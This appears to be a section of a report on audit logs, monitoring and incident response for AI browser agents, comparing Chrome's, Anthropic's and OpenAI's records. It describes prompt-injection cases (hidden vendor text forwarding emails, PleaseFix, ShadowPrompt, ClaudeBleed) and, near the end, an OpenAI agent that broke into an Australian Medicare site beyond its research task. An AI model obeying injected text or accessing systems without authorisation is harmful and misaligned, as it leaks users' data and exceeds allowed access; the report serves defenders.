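Any of the controls described so far can fail, and a good record of the agent's actions helps people respond when one does. For example, if hidden text in a vendor's message causes a user's agent to forward confidential emails, the record can show that the agent sent something the user never requested, which emails went out, and to what address. The company then knows whom to warn and can check whether other employees received the same message. The vendor can use the attacker's text to improve its filters. These steps can't recover the emails, but they can prevent further thefts.

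A record's value depends on who can read it and how detailed it is. Users may have a log of the agent's steps, administrators may have records for a whole organisation, and vendors monitor their own systems.

### What users can see

Chrome's agent lists each step in a work log as it works in a tab. The user can watch, pause the agent to take over, or stop the task, according to Parker. Berschadski explains that Chrome History also tags background pages the agent opened, so people can tell them apart from their own visits.

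The work log is most useful to someone watching the agent, but people often hand over a task so that they don't have to watch. The history tags last longer, though an ordinary history entry gives a page's title and address, not what the agent typed or clicked there.

Berschadski says the work log contains the agent's "exact logic". If that means the model's own explanation of its steps, that explanation is weaker evidence than the browser's record of a click, because a prompt injection that changes the model's behaviour could also change its explanation.

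Claude's newer Chrome side panel saves its sessions to the user's history, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome admin controls*, so the user can review them later. But users have no reason to do so just because a task was finished, and in the tests by Chen and colleagues, the agent usually completed both the user's task and the attacker's.

### What administrators can see

Companies need records that cover many employees and that an employee cannot simply delete. Anthropic and OpenAI provide such records, but only on some plans, and one company's records cover browsing better than the other's.

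| Record | Who can get it | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Claude session transcripts | Claude Enterprise customers | Prompts, responses, and tool calls and results, including in Claude in Chrome |
| Claude Activity Feed | Claude Enterprise and developer-platform customers | Events such as logins and changes to settings |
| Claude audit log export | Owners of an organisation's account | Organisation events from a limited period, with no chat content |
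| Cowork event stream | Claude Team and Enterprise customers | Prompts, tool use, errors and approval decisions in Cowork sessions |
| OpenAI Compliance Platform | Eligible ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu customers | Conversations, supported apps, sign-ins and Codex use |

Claude transcripts are the clearest example of a record that covers browser actions. Anthropic's *Retrieve session transcripts* defines a transcript as the sequence of prompts, responses, tool calls and tool results in one conversation. Claude uses tools to open and click on pages, so a transcript should show much of what it did on a website as well as what the user typed.

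Anthropic captures these sessions only while the user is signed in with an Enterprise account, according to *Compliance API*, its guide to the interface that supplies the records. If an employee uses the extension with a personal account, the company therefore gets no transcript. Administrators can prevent this with a Chrome policy that limits which organisation's accounts work with the extension.

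The audit log export, a spreadsheet file, is much less informative and can miss important changes. For example, an owner can let employees import their existing logins into Claude's built-in browser. According to Anthropic, the Compliance API records changes to this setting if the API is on, but the export doesn't list them as their own events. Someone who relied on the export might not find out when the company's exposure increased.

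Team customers cannot get the transcripts, but they can get the event stream in a common format called OpenTelemetry. According to Anthropic's *Monitor Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry*, the stream records whether the user approved or rejected an action, or whether it ran automatically under existing permissions. All events that follow from one prompt share a code. The newer Chrome side panel runs as a Cowork session, so the stream probably covers it too.

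The approval record would help show whether a person agreed to a harmful step, but not whether they understood it. The research on approval fatigue gives good reason to doubt that they did.

OpenAI's records are harder to assess. In December 2025, the company combined its logs in one platform that exports them within minutes as files that nobody can alter, according to OpenAI's *New tools for ChatGPT Enterprise*. The launch also added logs for administrators' actions, sign-ins and Codex. For apps, OpenAI says only that eligible administrators may be able to review "supported app activity". Lockdown Mode does not change which records are available.

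Fivetran's *OpenAI Compliance Platform* lists the OpenAI logs that the company, which copies data between business systems, can collect. The logs cover conversations, apps, Codex, custom agents and other activity, but none has a name that refers to browsing. Browser actions may still appear in the conversation or Codex logs. A company could check by having its agent visit a test page and fill in a harmless form, then looking for both actions in the logs.

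Fivetran can fetch only the last 30 days of several of these logs, so a company that connects it after an incident may be too late to get the records it needs. According to Anthropic's *Visibility*, Anthropic keeps the Activity Feed for six years, but the feed records events without the content of a session. Transcripts of Cowork sessions in Anthropic's cloud have no default time limit. However, if Claude started a session from a chat, deleting the chat also deletes the session, which could destroy evidence.

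### Collecting logs without checking them

A log helps detect an attack only if a person or program checks it for signs of one. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu et al., March 2026) reported that three open-source web agents, Browser Use 0.9.0, Nanobrowser 0.1.12 and Skyvern 0.2.20, kept browsing records for later review but did not pair them with automated detection. Three coding agents in the same survey had the same gap.

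The researchers counted a defence as fully supported if it was automatic and comprehensive, even if it sometimes made mistakes. They counted it as partially supported if it covered only some threats or required substantial manual work. By that standard, a log that a person has to read does not count as fully supported, however detailed it is.

Kim and colleagues argue that monitoring a whole session can expose an attack whose individual steps all look harmless, such as stealing bank details through a forum reply.

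Detecting attacks from an agent's logs is difficult because the agent may do the same task differently each time, which makes unusual behaviour hard to define. Fixed rules miss new attacks, while detectors that learn are slower and attackers can still evade them. A false alarm from a log detector takes some of an analyst's time but, unlike one from a page filter, doesn't interrupt the user's task, so a company can investigate more borderline cases.

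The finding describes particular versions of products that were changing quickly, so later releases may have added detection. It also doesn't necessarily apply to every commercial browser. Chrome's page classifier and critic check for attacks while the agent runs, which is different from searching records of past sessions for missed attacks.

Companies that use Claude can buy such a search from an outside vendor. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Compliance API integrations* lists dozens of products. CrowdStrike, for example, offers detection and automated response, while Dash Security and Akto say they detect prompt injection. These are the sellers' own descriptions, and they don't include detection rates. The page mentions session content from Cowork and Claude Code but not from Claude in Chrome, so a buyer should ask whether a product processes browser sessions.

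Anthropic also offers "inference hooks", which send prompts to a company's own security server before they reach the model. The server can block a prompt, whereas the Compliance API only supplies records afterwards.

### Telling the agent's actions from the user's

Suppose a company discovers that someone shared a confidential folder with an outsider. The file service's log records an employee's account, but it may not show whether the employee or their browser agent shared the folder, because both use the same signed-in session.

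Security tools that look for stolen passwords or strange logins have the same difficulty, because there may be no unusual login to find, "just a legitimate identity moving fast" (Borah, 2026, *Top 6 Claude in Chrome Security Risks to Model*). Borah's example is PleaseFix, a set of attacks that researchers disclosed at the 2026 Black Hat conference. A single request to summarise an inbox led Claude in Chrome to leak Gmail messages, share the victim's Google Drive and give the attacker control of several accounts. Borah works for Akto, which sells monitoring for AI agents, and so has an interest in stressing the problem. But the basic point holds because an agent working in a logged-in session does not need to log in again.

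Berschadski describes Chrome's history tags as something employees can see in their browser, not as a mark on the requests that websites receive. A bank reviewing a disputed transfer would therefore not find the tag in its own log, and would need evidence from the customer's computer or from Google.

A hosted agent may be easier to identify because it connects from the vendor's servers rather than the user's usual network address. If the agent runs in the user's browser, an investigator would have to compare the times in the agent's record with those in the website's log. A company with Claude transcripts could try this. Most individuals have no access to a website's logs, so they would have trouble proving that they did not press the button themselves.

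An agent could instead have its own identity. Kim and colleagues distinguish between identifying the user, the agent and the task. A task identity would expire when the work was done, and a shop could record that an agent placed an order for Alice during one shopping task. The survey found no such identity management in the three web agents. It also notes that people disagree about whether responsibility for an action should lie with the person, the agent or the task, and that the answer often differs between fields.

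Until websites support something like this, giving the agent a separate account with limited permissions is a reasonable substitute where a service allows it. The service's ordinary log would then show which account acted, and the agent could not reach everything the employee can.

The agent's own record can be misleading too. ShadowPrompt, a flaw that researchers disclosed in March 2026, let any website silently send prompts to Claude's extension as though the user had typed them. A transcript from such a session might present the attacker's words as the user's. Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 1.0.41 of the extension, but it is a reason not to treat a "user" label in a log as proof that the user wrote the text.

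### The privacy cost

A full record of an agent's browsing also contains private information about the user. If the agent reads an inbox to find one invoice, the logged tool results may contain many unrelated messages. An employee who uses an agent on a work account to reschedule a medical appointment could leave the details in a transcript that the company's reviewers can read.

Kim and colleagues point out that more detailed logs make attacks easier to detect but take up more storage and computing power and expose more private information. They add that researchers have done little work on privacy controls for long-running agents that keep adding to their logs. Such a log could also be a good target for thieves because it holds information from many sites.

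The vendor's own monitoring has a similar drawback, because Anthropic can keep the screenshots that Claude's safety checks use. Claude in Chrome also does not support zero data retention, under which a vendor agrees not to keep a customer's data. The extension is therefore a poor choice for an organisation that is not allowed to let an outside company store what is on its screens.

Software can remove some secrets before they reach a log. The three web agents in the survey already remove secrets to keep them from the companies that run their models. Browser Use replaces secrets chosen by the user with placeholders, Nanobrowser redacts patterns such as card numbers and email addresses, and Skyvern hides one-time passwords. Pattern matching works well for card numbers, which have a predictable form, but it would not recognise a sentence about someone's illness.

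A company could also keep some details longer than others, such as times, sites and approval decisions for a year and the full text of pages for a few months. It could still trace which accounts an attack had reached, although a late investigation might not recover the exact words of the injection. This seems better than keeping everything, since most sessions will never need investigating.

### Bug bounties and repairs

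Vendors also learn of failures through bug bounties, which pay outsiders to report them. Google revised its bounty rules in December 2025 to explain how they apply to Chrome's agent. It offers up to $20,000 for a demonstrated breach of the agent's security boundaries.

The bounty gives researchers a clear place to send reports and a reason to send them privately. But requiring them to demonstrate a breach may exclude design weaknesses that become dangerous only when someone finds a working injection. OpenAI declined the University of Washington's report because it lacked a complete attack. A vendor that wants to hear about weaknesses early should accept such reports, even if it pays less for them.

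In May 2026, researchers disclosed ClaudeBleed, a flaw that let another Chrome extension with no declared permissions give commands to Claude. Anthropic released a partial fix in version 1.0.70, but researchers got around it within a day, according to Borah.

Google can send fixes to users quickly through Chrome's automatic updates. An update protects later sessions but doesn't help people who were already attacked. To find those people, a vendor needs records of who used the faulty version and what the agent did. It then has to notify them.

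### The Medicare portal breach

On June 19, 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. It was an internal agent without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, and its task was to research medical spending. It had already tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian agency, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

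OpenAI later told the government that the model had sent instructions through the site's public reporting interface, without a private account or password. The breach therefore came through the web, but the agent may not have used a browser, and there is no sign of a hostile page or an injection. The incident is evidence about detection and disclosure, but it does not show how well browser products resist attacks.

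| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent enters the portal and retrieves public and non-public data |
| By August 12 | OpenAI's security team documents the incident |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
| September 11 | The agency's security staff find the email in a daily check of the inbox |
| September 15 | They confirm the vulnerability |
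| About September 19 | The Prime Minister's office and national cyber security officials learn of it |

OpenAI found the breach by reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It could evidently reconstruct much of what had happened from its records. The agent had read parts of the site's program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. But nobody documented this for up to 54 days, so the records did not help anyone stop the agent. A company that could retrieve only 30 days of logs might have had no logs of the breach left to examine.

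OpenAI then took at least another 29 days to notify the agency. Its email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, where it waited almost 36 hours. Better handling by the government would have saved several days, while faster detection and notification by OpenAI could have saved most of the 83 days between the breach and the email.

OpenAI said its review found no evidence that the model had accessed patient-level records, personal information or credentials. Nothing in the timeline suggests that Services Australia had noticed the intrusion before the email arrived. A website operator in that position depends heavily on the AI company's account, because the company has the record of what the agent did.

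Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI had taken too long to reveal the breach, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026). On September 28, OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) for the unauthorised access and for its response. It also promised to work with Australia on how AI developers and governments identify and disclose such incidents.

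In November, the Australian government announced plans to make reporting of AI breaches mandatory and to create a regulator (Reuters, *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, 2026). It intends to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027. A reporting deadline could shorten the delay in this case between finding the breach and telling the agency. It would do less to shorten the delay before the breach was found, unless the law also required companies to check their agents' records promptly.
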